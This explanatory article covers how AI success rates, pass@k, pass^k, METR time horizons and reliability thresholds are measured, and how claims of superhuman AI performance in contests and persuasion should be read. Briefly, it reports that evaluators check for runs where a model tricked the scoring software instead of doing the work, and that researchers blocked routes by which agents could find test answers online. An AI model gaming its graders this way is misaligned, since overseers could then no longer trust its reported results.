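# Success rates, reliability thresholds and claims of superhuman AI performance

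## What do a success rate and a claim of superhuman performance each say?

An AI system's success rate is the share of its attempts at a task that succeed. People cite success rates to show that a system is dependable enough to use or that it outperforms humans, and these two claims are easily confused. A dispute in May 2026 was about dependability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, maintains a chart called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. This meant that METR expected the model to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Many readers were alarmed, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is no evidence of reliable performance.

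### Tasks, runs and thresholds

A *task* is a problem with a success criterion, such as a set of tests that a program must pass, a known answer or a grader's verdict. A *run* is one attempt at a task. The *success rate* is the fraction of runs that succeed, either for one task or averaged over a set of tasks. A *threshold* is the success rate that a system must reach before someone will agree that it can do the task. Whoever makes the claim chooses the threshold, because the data don't determine it.

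A model's success rate depends partly on the limits set for each run and on how strictly reviewers check the results. METR runs each task six times independently, for around 1,000 runs in all, and limits the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. Software scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring software instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary.

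An average also conceals how the successes fall across the tasks. Suppose that three imaginary systems each attempt the same four tasks six times:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Task 2 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Task 3 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Task 4 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks that meet a 50% threshold | 2 | 4 | 2 |
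| Tasks that meet an 80% threshold | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who knows System A's record can give it tasks 1 and 2 and do the other two herself. Its 50% average depends on the mix of tasks. Adding two more that it always solves would raise the average to 67% with no change in the system. The work can't be divided this way with System B, because it has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task. A second attempt is worth making with System B, provided that somebody can recognise the good result, but not with System A. Two other measures, pass@k (the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (the probability that all k succeed), can distinguish systems with the same average.

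Real systems look most like System C. METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It reports that the model always succeeded at roughly a third of them, always failed at another third, and got mixed results across runs on the rest. "Always" here means in every run METR made, and METR usually makes six runs per task.

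### An absolute and a relative standard

Whether a 50% success rate is good depends on the standard used. An absolute standard is the reliability the job requires, regardless of how reliable people are at it. A relative standard requires the system to be at least as reliable as a stated group of people on the same tasks.

The absolute standard can differ between users of the same system. A reader who commented on Marcus's essay wrote that a 50% success rate is very useful to a developer who reviews everything before it ships, because he can keep the successes and discard the rest, but disastrous for a firm that sends the output straight to customers. The reader estimated that unsupervised commercial use requires a rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%, but gave no evidence for that range.

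A system can outperform people and still fall short of an absolute standard of reliability. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and several groups of human persuaders argued for British policy positions in text chats with members of the public. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI's advantage was large, but just over half of the opponents still did not support the position. Someone who needed to persuade one particular opponent, such as a committee member with the casting vote, could not count on the AI to do it.

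The reverse case, in which a system does worse than a professional but well enough for the task, is more familiar. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", think people can use a machine translation app to read a sign even if the app is only equal to, or somewhat better than, an unskilled person. A traveller looking for the exit doesn't need a professional translator, although one would do better.

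### Better than which people?

A claim of superhuman performance compares a system with people, and it means little until the speaker says which people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises this question but leaves the details aside. It uses roughly the median human as its standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that standard in nearly every domain.

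Even "the average person" can be defined in several ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a more demanding standard, a well-educated adult. All of these standards are easy to exceed on tasks that need special training. Most adults, for example, cannot write a working computer program.

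Morris and colleagues avoid that difficulty by ranking systems mostly against people who have the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for instance, competes only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Their scale runs as follows, with their own examples of systems that do one narrow kind of task:

| Level | Performance required | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
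| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

"Better than the average expert" is two levels below "better than 99% of experts", and Morris and colleagues reserve "superhuman" for the top level. They place the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo one level below that, even though Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion in a match and AlphaGo beat one of the strongest players alive, possibly because both machines lost games in those matches. To earn a level as a *general* system, an AI must reach the required performance on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify the exact proportion, but they expect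 it to be very high and probably short of 100%.

A percentile is a place in a ranking of people and doesn't show how often anyone succeeds. If the median specialist solves 10% of a set of very hard problems and the specialist at the 90th percentile solves 30%, a system that solves 35% would count as Expert, even though it fails almost two times in three. If nearly every trained person gets a routine procedure right 999 times in 1,000, a system that gets it right 99 times in 100 would fall short of Competent, even though it succeeds far more often than the Expert system.

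A definition that forecasters now use has the same gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the occupation, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The definition specifies a professional's rank and a share of tasks but no success rate, so it leaves open how often the system has to do better at a task before that task counts.

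The conditions of a comparison matter as much as the choice of people. Morris and colleagues point out that comparing a self-driving car with a person driving without modern safety aids would be of little use to a regulator, because the realistic alternative is a driver who has them. Canaan and Togelius (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed claims about machines that beat people at games and concluded that no completely fair comparison exists. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that claims of superhuman language understanding at the time were ungrounded, because of faults in the test data and in how researchers measured humans and machines. It added that, because of the same faults, nobody could show that humans were still ahead. Neither paper tested the systems of 2026, but both explain why a reader who sees only the word "superhuman"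 has reason to ask how the comparison was set up.

### A contest win and an average effect

In September 2025 OpenAI ran a system on the problems from the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three university students have five hours to solve a set of programming problems. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), the system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. The claim is that the system did better than the best human team, and the evidence is a single contest.

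The system solved all 12 problems, but its success rate depends on what counts as a run. Its first submission was correct for 11 problems, and it needed nine submissions for the hardest. If a run is everything the system does on one problem within the five hours, the rate is 12 of 12, or 100%. If only first submissions count, it is 11 of 12, or 92%. If every submission is a run, it is 12 of 20, or 60%. ICPC teams may also resubmit, so the right comparison with the students is 12 problems solved against their 11. Someone who wanted code that works the first time would care more about the 92%.

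The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, its system worked under the same conditions as the students, with the same problem sheet, the same time limit and an official judge. The system could compile and test its programs but had no internet access. The conditions may not have been fully equal, though. In a forum thread that jonathanirvings (2025) started, a commenter quotes a press release according to which OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". This evidence is second-hand and vague, but a difference in conditions could matter because OpenAI led by only one problem. A model from Google DeepMind solved 10 problems in the same contest, including one that no human team solved, but the best human team did better overall.

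One set of 12 problems gives little idea of how often the system would come first if the organisers set 12 new ones. Two later contests add a little evidence. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals of July 2026, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points against the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) notes that its opponents were 12 of the best competitive programmers in the world, and that there were two problems that none of them solved. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that another system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics,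 where the top human scored 498.27. The Olympiad is for secondary-school pupils, so "best individual" means something different there. Three wins make luck a poor explanation of AI's strength at contest programming, but they came from three different systems, and nobody has measured how often any one of them would win again.

The persuasion study used a different kind of measure. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. They defined a persuader's effect as how much higher average agreement was after the chat than among participants who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The elite debaters, 56 people who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament, had an effect of 8.3 points. The AI models' effect was 4.6 points larger, with a 95% confidence interval from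 3.1 to 6.1.

That calculation doesn't classify each conversation as a success or a failure. An average shift of 13 points could come from a small shift in everyone or a large shift in a few people, just as 50% could describe any of the three imaginary systems above. The 48% figure for opponents is a success rate because the researchers checked whether each person ended on the supporting side.

The AI could be better than the 56 debaters on average and still be worse than one of them. The researchers therefore estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI's. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which makes exceptional people harder to detect. Without that adjustment, three estimates were above the AI's at the nominal 5% significance level, fewer than the roughly 16 that chance alone would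 produce. The study is strong evidence that the AI was better than elite debaters on average, and decent but less direct evidence that it was better than the best individual who took part.

Much of the advantage came from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who by then had about eight hours of coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's advantage over all the human persuaders combined had also shrunk, from 5.6 points just after the conversation to 1.5.

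## What do repeated runs of the same task show that an average hides?

The imaginary systems A, B and C described above all succeed in half of their runs, but someone who tried every task three times would get very different results from them. Two measures show this difference. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. Researchers usually average each measure over a set of tasks. With a single run, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

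### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator for pass@k in 2021 to evaluate models that write short programs. A programmer can generate several programs, test them and keep one that works, so one success in k attempts may be enough.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents (AI models that act through software tools as well as writing text). The agent chats with a simulated customer, follows a company's written policy and changes bookings or orders in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state. An airline can't process one refund request eight times and keep the best result, and customers with identical requests expect identical treatment. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites a τ-bench finding that agents with a 60% success rate on single runs could show only 25% consistency over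 repeated trials.

Both estimators come from counting. Suppose that a researcher runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. She then imagines drawing k of those n runs at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible groups, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. Therefore:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

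System C, for example, succeeded in 4 of its 6 runs at task 2. There are 20 ways to choose three runs from six, and 4 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 4/20, or 20%. With only two failures on record, no group of three can consist entirely of failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Averaging over all four tasks gives:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
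| Average success rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| pass^3 | 50% | 5% | 30% |

System B nearly always solves a task at least once in three runs and hardly ever solves it all three times.

### Why variation between tasks raises pass^k

The gap widens with more runs. Take two agents that both average 80%. A uniform agent has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its chance of succeeding eight times in a row (pass^8) is 0.8^8, or 17%. A split agent always succeeds at 80% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so its pass^8 is 80%.

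Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the correct pass^k only if the agent has the same success rate on every task. Any variation between tasks makes the true pass^k higher. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at one task and 70% at another has an average of 80%, and 0.8² is 64%. Its actual chances of two successes in a row are 81% and 49%, which average 65%. With two runs, the gap always equals the variance of the success rates, which here is 0.1², or one percentage point. With more runs, the size of the gap changes, but the true pass^k is still higher because the curve x^k bends upwards. The average height of such a curve at several points is greater than its height at the average point, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The same argument applied to failures shows that variation lowers pass@k. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every task has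 a pass@8 above 99.999%, while one that always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest has a pass@8 of 80%.

An agent with an average success rate of *a* has a pass^*k* between *a*^*k* and *a*. With an 80% average and eight runs, pass^8 could be anywhere from 17% to 80%, and only repeated runs can narrow that range.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, made such runs with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The tasks came from OSWorld, a test that uses ordinary desktop and web software. The last column below shows what pass^3 would be if each agent were uniform:

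| Model | Success rate (pass^1) | All three runs succeed (pass^3) | pass^1 cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

All three are closer to the split agent than to the uniform one, so they will succeed again on many of the tasks they have already solved. But there are still many tasks on which they succeed only some of the time. Over ten runs, the GPT-5 agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%, so its results were mixed on about 42%. That is a larger share than the third that METR found for the same model on software tasks.

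These figures also matter for claims that agents outperform people. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that strong agents now solve more OSWorld tasks than the people in the human baselines, but that the published scores come from single runs, averages over runs or the best of several attempts. A higher average supports the claim that an agent succeeds more often than those people, but it doesn't show whether the agent would beat them at getting the same task right ten times out of ten.

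### An estimate from a single task

The estimator for pass^k works well when a researcher averages it over many tasks and badly when she applies it to one. Suppose that an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task. The formula puts pass^8 at C(8, 8) / C(10, 8), which is 1/45, or 2.2%. Yet if the agent's true success rate is 80%, its chance of eight successes in a row is 17%. The following table shows what the formula would give an agent whose true rate really is 80%:

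| Successes in 10 runs | Chance of this result | Estimate of pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the estimates average exactly 0.8^8, or about 17%, so the formula is correct on average. But more than six times in ten it gives 2.2% or less, far below the agent's real chance of eight straight successes.

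The obvious alternative, raising the observed rate of 0.8 to the eighth power, overestimates pass^8 on average. It gives a sensible figure for 8 successes in 10, but if the true success rate is 0.8, the estimate averages 29% over all possible results of ten runs, while the true pass^8 is 17%. This happens because taking the eighth power raises the estimate more after lucky results than it lowers it after unlucky ones. Averaging over more tasks would not remove that error, whereas the counting formula's errors tend to cancel, so the counting formula is the better choice for a large test. For a single task, reporting "8 of 10" is more honest than giving any figure for pass^8.

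It is easy to read too much into small tests for the same reason. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users different personalities, such as confrontational or easily distracted, and reported pass rates of 50% and 100% for different personalities on the same task. Their customer-support experiment had only 19 conversations across five tasks, so a single conversation could account for a gap like that, although it is quite plausible that an agent copes better with patient customers.

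### Four parts of reliability

An agent may also behave differently when someone rewords the request or a website fails to load. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats consistency as one of four parts of reliability. The other three are robustness (whether the agent still performs well when conditions change), predictability (whether its confidence indicates when it will fail) and safety (how much harm its failures cause), which the paper takes from engineering standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars.

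The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench supplied 26 airline tasks, down from its original 50 because other researchers had found errors in 24, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then had another model reword each instruction in five ways, in the style of hurried users who make typos and abbreviate. They also made software tools fail at random, and changed the formats of dates and the names of data fields. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded.

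One measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs per task, five successes or five failures score 1, and a four–one split scores 0.36. A three–two split scores 0.04, as when an airline agent approves the same refund request in three runs and refuses it in two.

The score is easier to interpret as the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. With five runs per task, that chance is 0.625 times the difference between 1 and the score. GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, so two of its runs at the same task would end differently about 18% of the time. Combined with its 71.1% success rate, this means it would get a task right twice in a row about 62% of the time.

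The study's preprint gives lower figures, which should be ignored because an error in its formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same result. The final version corrects this. The researchers also blocked three ways agents could have found the GAIA answers, including through copies of the test on public websites.

The dashboard's scores for the 15 agents, averaged over the two tests, run as follows:

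| Measure | What it shows | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether runs of a task agree | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Prompt robustness | Success rate with reworded instructions, relative to normal | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Environment robustness | Success rate with changed formats, relative to normal | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Fault robustness | Success rate with failing tools, relative to normal | 0.81 | 1.00 |
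| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

### Consistent failure

Outcome consistency measures agreement between runs, whether they succeed or fail, so an agent that failed every run would score a perfect 1. The least accurate agent in the study succeeded in only 16.7% of its runs but scored 0.80, well above GPT-5.5. A high consistency score therefore can't support a claim that a system outperforms people. Pass^k avoids this problem because an agent that always fails has a pass^k of zero.

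Accuracy limits how low an agent's outcome consistency can be, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. An agent that succeeds half the time can score anywhere from 0 to 1 for consistency, but one that succeeds 16.7% of the time can't score below 0.44, because most of its runs fail and so agree with each other. The least consistent agent scored 0.55 and had an accuracy of 50.3%, close to the level at which runs can disagree most.

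A faulty test can also produce consistent results, because a competent agent will fail every time on a task whose answer key is wrong. Accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the original 50, but consistency did not reliably improve.

The agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. They scored between 0.77 and 0.90 for using the same mix of actions in every run, but between 0.58 and 0.78 for taking them in the same order. This inconsistency matters to an auditor who has to check each step, but much less to a customer who only wants the right refund. In creative work, variety may be an advantage.

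### Rewording, faults and confidence

The agents coped well with failing tools, and eight of the 15 got a perfect score for fault robustness, but the test was fairly gentle. The researchers made each tool call fail with a probability of 20%, but the pseudocode in their appendix retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error would then reach the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Rabanser and colleagues say their changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

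Rewording the instructions did more damage. The most sensitive agent kept only 76% of its normal success rate, while GPT-5.5 kept 95%. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because a misunderstanding at the start of a web search can lead the agent to the wrong pages, while the airline system in τ-bench offers only a few valid actions. Averaging runs that all use the same wording would hide this source of failure.

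An agent's stated confidence can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, at about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. A code-review program that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every review is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which reviews to check. Discrimination measures how well stated confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would score 0.5.

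Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, and discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent in the study, which succeeded in 80.0% of its runs, tied for the lowest discrimination score, 0.54. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 60.3% of its runs and scored 0.795 for outcome consistency, so two of its runs at the same task would disagree only about 13% of the time. It mostly failed at the same tasks each time, but its discrimination was 0.567, so its stated confidence gave little indication of which tasks those were. Running the tasks repeatedly and checking the results would reveal far more than asking the agent how sure it was.

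A language model judged safety by reading records of the agents' work. Newer agents broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The researchers report safety separately from the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

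### Does greater ability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of that contrast comes from the scale. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and every agent scored at least 0.84 for robustness, which raises even the lowest overall score. Princeton's direct comparisons between generations are better evidence for the conclusion. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Reliability also depends on the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives an overall reliability of 0.79 on one of the two tests and 0.89 on the other.

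Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability wouldn't need separate attention in a model with perfect accuracy, since it would also be perfectly consistent. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and will probably remain so on new tests because researchers keep making the tests harder. Without perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ as much as Systems A and B do, and engineers can more easily find and fix failures that always fall on the same tasks.

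The critic is right that greater ability makes measuring pass^k redundant, but only when failures are rare compared with the number of times the agent has to succeed. For an agent that averages 80%, pass^8 can be anywhere from 17% to 80%. For one that averages 99%, it must be between 92% and 99%, so the average is a close estimate of pass^8. Over 100 runs, however, the second agent's pass^k can be anywhere from 37% to 99%.

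The four most accurate agents also rank first to fourth for overall reliability, which gives the critic some further support. But smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. Their study used only two tests, with one agent program for each, so other programs might give different results.

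### Where the variation comes from

Language models choose their words partly at random, which is the simplest explanation for mixed results. But runs still differed when Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off wherever the model allowed it. Small rounding differences in the hardware, which depend on how busy the servers are, can change a word, and that can lead to a different series of actions.

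Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed these hardware effects as well, in three smaller models. The share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. For all three models, pass^3 was still well below the average success rate of a single run (pass^1). Random word choice therefore explains only part of the variation between runs, and removing it can make a model repeat a bad choice as easily as a good one.

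With the stronger models, the researchers changed the surroundings and the instructions. The table gives pass^3 under each condition:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the computer environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

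Only Claude did significantly worse after cosmetic changes. Clearer instructions made a larger difference. With them, the number of tasks GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose by 48. Telling an agent what it had got wrong and letting it retry helped even more, though this requires someone who can recognise a failure.

The researchers used the scoring program to write the clearer instructions, so each one stated what the program would check. Some of the original inconsistency therefore came from agents interpreting ambiguous requests differently from run to run. A person given the same request would also have to guess what it meant, so a comparison between agents and people is only fair if both get the same wording. An agent that looks unreliable on vague instructions may be considerably better on precise ones. A refined plan had a less even effect, helping GPT-5 but making little difference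 to Claude.

### Graded answers and repeated human attempts

Many answers are only partly right. For such answers, OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which grades AI responses in conversations about health, uses a worst-of-k score. This takes k answers to the same question, keeps the lowest grade, and averages the lowest grades over all questions. Suppose a model answers one question five times and gets 90, 90, 80, 80 and 30 out of 100. The average is 74. The lower grade in a random pair averages 61, and the lowest of all five is 30. When answers can only pass or fail, worst-of-k is the same as pass^k, since the lowest of k grades is a pass only when all of them are.

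The repeated runs described here all come from AI systems. Rabanser and colleagues cite a human accuracy of over 90% on GAIA but did not have the same people attempt the same questions again, so their study can't show whether agents are more or less consistent than people. Consistency could change whether people or agents score higher. If people had a 90% chance of success on every question, with errors occurring at random, they would have a 43% chance of getting the same question right eight times in a row. An agent that always solved 80% of the questions and never solved the rest would have a lower average, but it would get 80% of the questions right eight times in a row.

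Consistency across repeated attempts would be harder to measure in people than in machines. Researchers can start each run of an agent afresh, but a person remembers the question and may repeat her previous answer. Giving the question to eight different people avoids the memory problem, but it mixes differences in skill between them with each person's slips.

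## How much does the threshold change the result?

GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% threshold and 25 minutes at an 80% threshold. Both figures come from METR's evaluation of the model, as summarised in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). They are based on the same runs of the same tasks, so the difference comes entirely from the threshold. The size of the drop depends on how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

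### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, as they do the tasks. It pays them to work as quickly as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, it counts as a 2-hour task. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The people start with no knowledge of the project, so a 2-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. An engineer who already knew the code would probably be quicker.

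The tasks take from about one second to more than 20 hours. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The AI model then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls off with length. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so going from 10 minutes to 20 makes as much difference as going from 10 hours to 20. METR chooses the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR reduces their weight. A family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

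The last step is to find the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. This length measures difficulty, not the time the AI spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task doesn't lengthen it, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Why METR uses 50%

METR says it chose its threshold mainly because performance at a very high threshold would be hard to measure accurately. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which would make them hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks would also distort the result more. If scoring errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99%.

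The curve's shape also makes the 50% horizon easy to measure. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so an error in the success rate changes the horizon least there. On GPT-5's curve, an error of one percentage point would change the 50% horizon by about 5%. The same error near the top would more than double the result, because the 98% horizon is about 2.4 times as long as the 99% horizon. Ease of measurement has no bearing on whether a 50% success rate is good enough for any particular job.

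### From 50% to 80%

The relation between the two horizons is easiest to see in terms of odds, the number of successes for each failure. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1. Write *b* for the slope per doubling of task length, which is β multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2. Each time the task gets twice as long, the odds shrink by a factor of e^*b*. To raise them fourfold, one has to halve the task 1.386/*b* times, because 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. Therefore:

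80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.386/*b*)

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes and its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, which implies that *b* is about 0.56. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts its odds of success by 43%. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 5.5, or about two and a half halvings.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. The two horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, which implies a flatter curve, with *b* at about 0.41. Each doubling of task length reduces the model's odds of success by only a third. Opus 4.5 appears able to handle tasks twice as long as GPT-5 can if only the 50% horizons are compared, but the two models are practically equal at 80%.

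On these figures, the order reverses at thresholds above about 82%. The two models' curves cross at that success rate, for tasks of about 21 minutes, and GPT-5's curve is higher for shorter tasks.

### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks:

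success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The model has no slope to fit, so the ratios between horizons are the same for every agent. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The table compares these predictions with the logistic curves that pass through the reported 50% and 80% horizons:

| Threshold | GPT-5, logistic curve | GPT-5, constant risk | Opus 4.5, logistic curve | Opus 4.5, constant risk |
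|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 min | 137 min | 289 min | 289 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min | 7 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 29 sec | 2 min | 7 sec | 4 min |

Only the 50% and 80% rows of the logistic columns come from METR's results. At 80%, both models do worse than a constant risk would predict, and Opus 4.5 does much worse. Both fail more often at short tasks than Ord's model predicts, and succeed more often at long ones.

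One possible explanation is that the risk of failure falls as the work goes on. An agent that has understood the problem and got its tools working might be less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last, allows for this. Its exponent is 1 when the risk is constant and below 1 when it falls. GPT-5's two horizons correspond to an exponent of about 0.67, and Opus 4.5's to about 0.48.

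Differences between tasks could produce the same pattern without any change in risk during a task. For example, an agent might face two kinds of task, equally common at every length, and have a half-life of 1 hour on one kind and 16 hours on the other. Across both kinds, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, even though its risk per minute is constant within each kind. Almost all its failures on short tasks would come from the kind it is bad at. This explanation fits GPT-5, which had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon.

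Neither model's figures show a curve steeper than Ord's. A steeper curve would mean that the risk of failure at each point rises as a task goes on, perhaps because early mistakes pile up or the agent loses track of what it has done.

### Why the curve can't supply a 99% horizon

The formula for the 80% horizon works for any threshold. For 99%, the odds of success have to rise to 99 to 1, which means halving Opus 4.5's 50% horizon more than 11 times, to the seven seconds in the table. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody who needs 99% reliability should give Opus 4.5 a task that takes a person longer than seven seconds.

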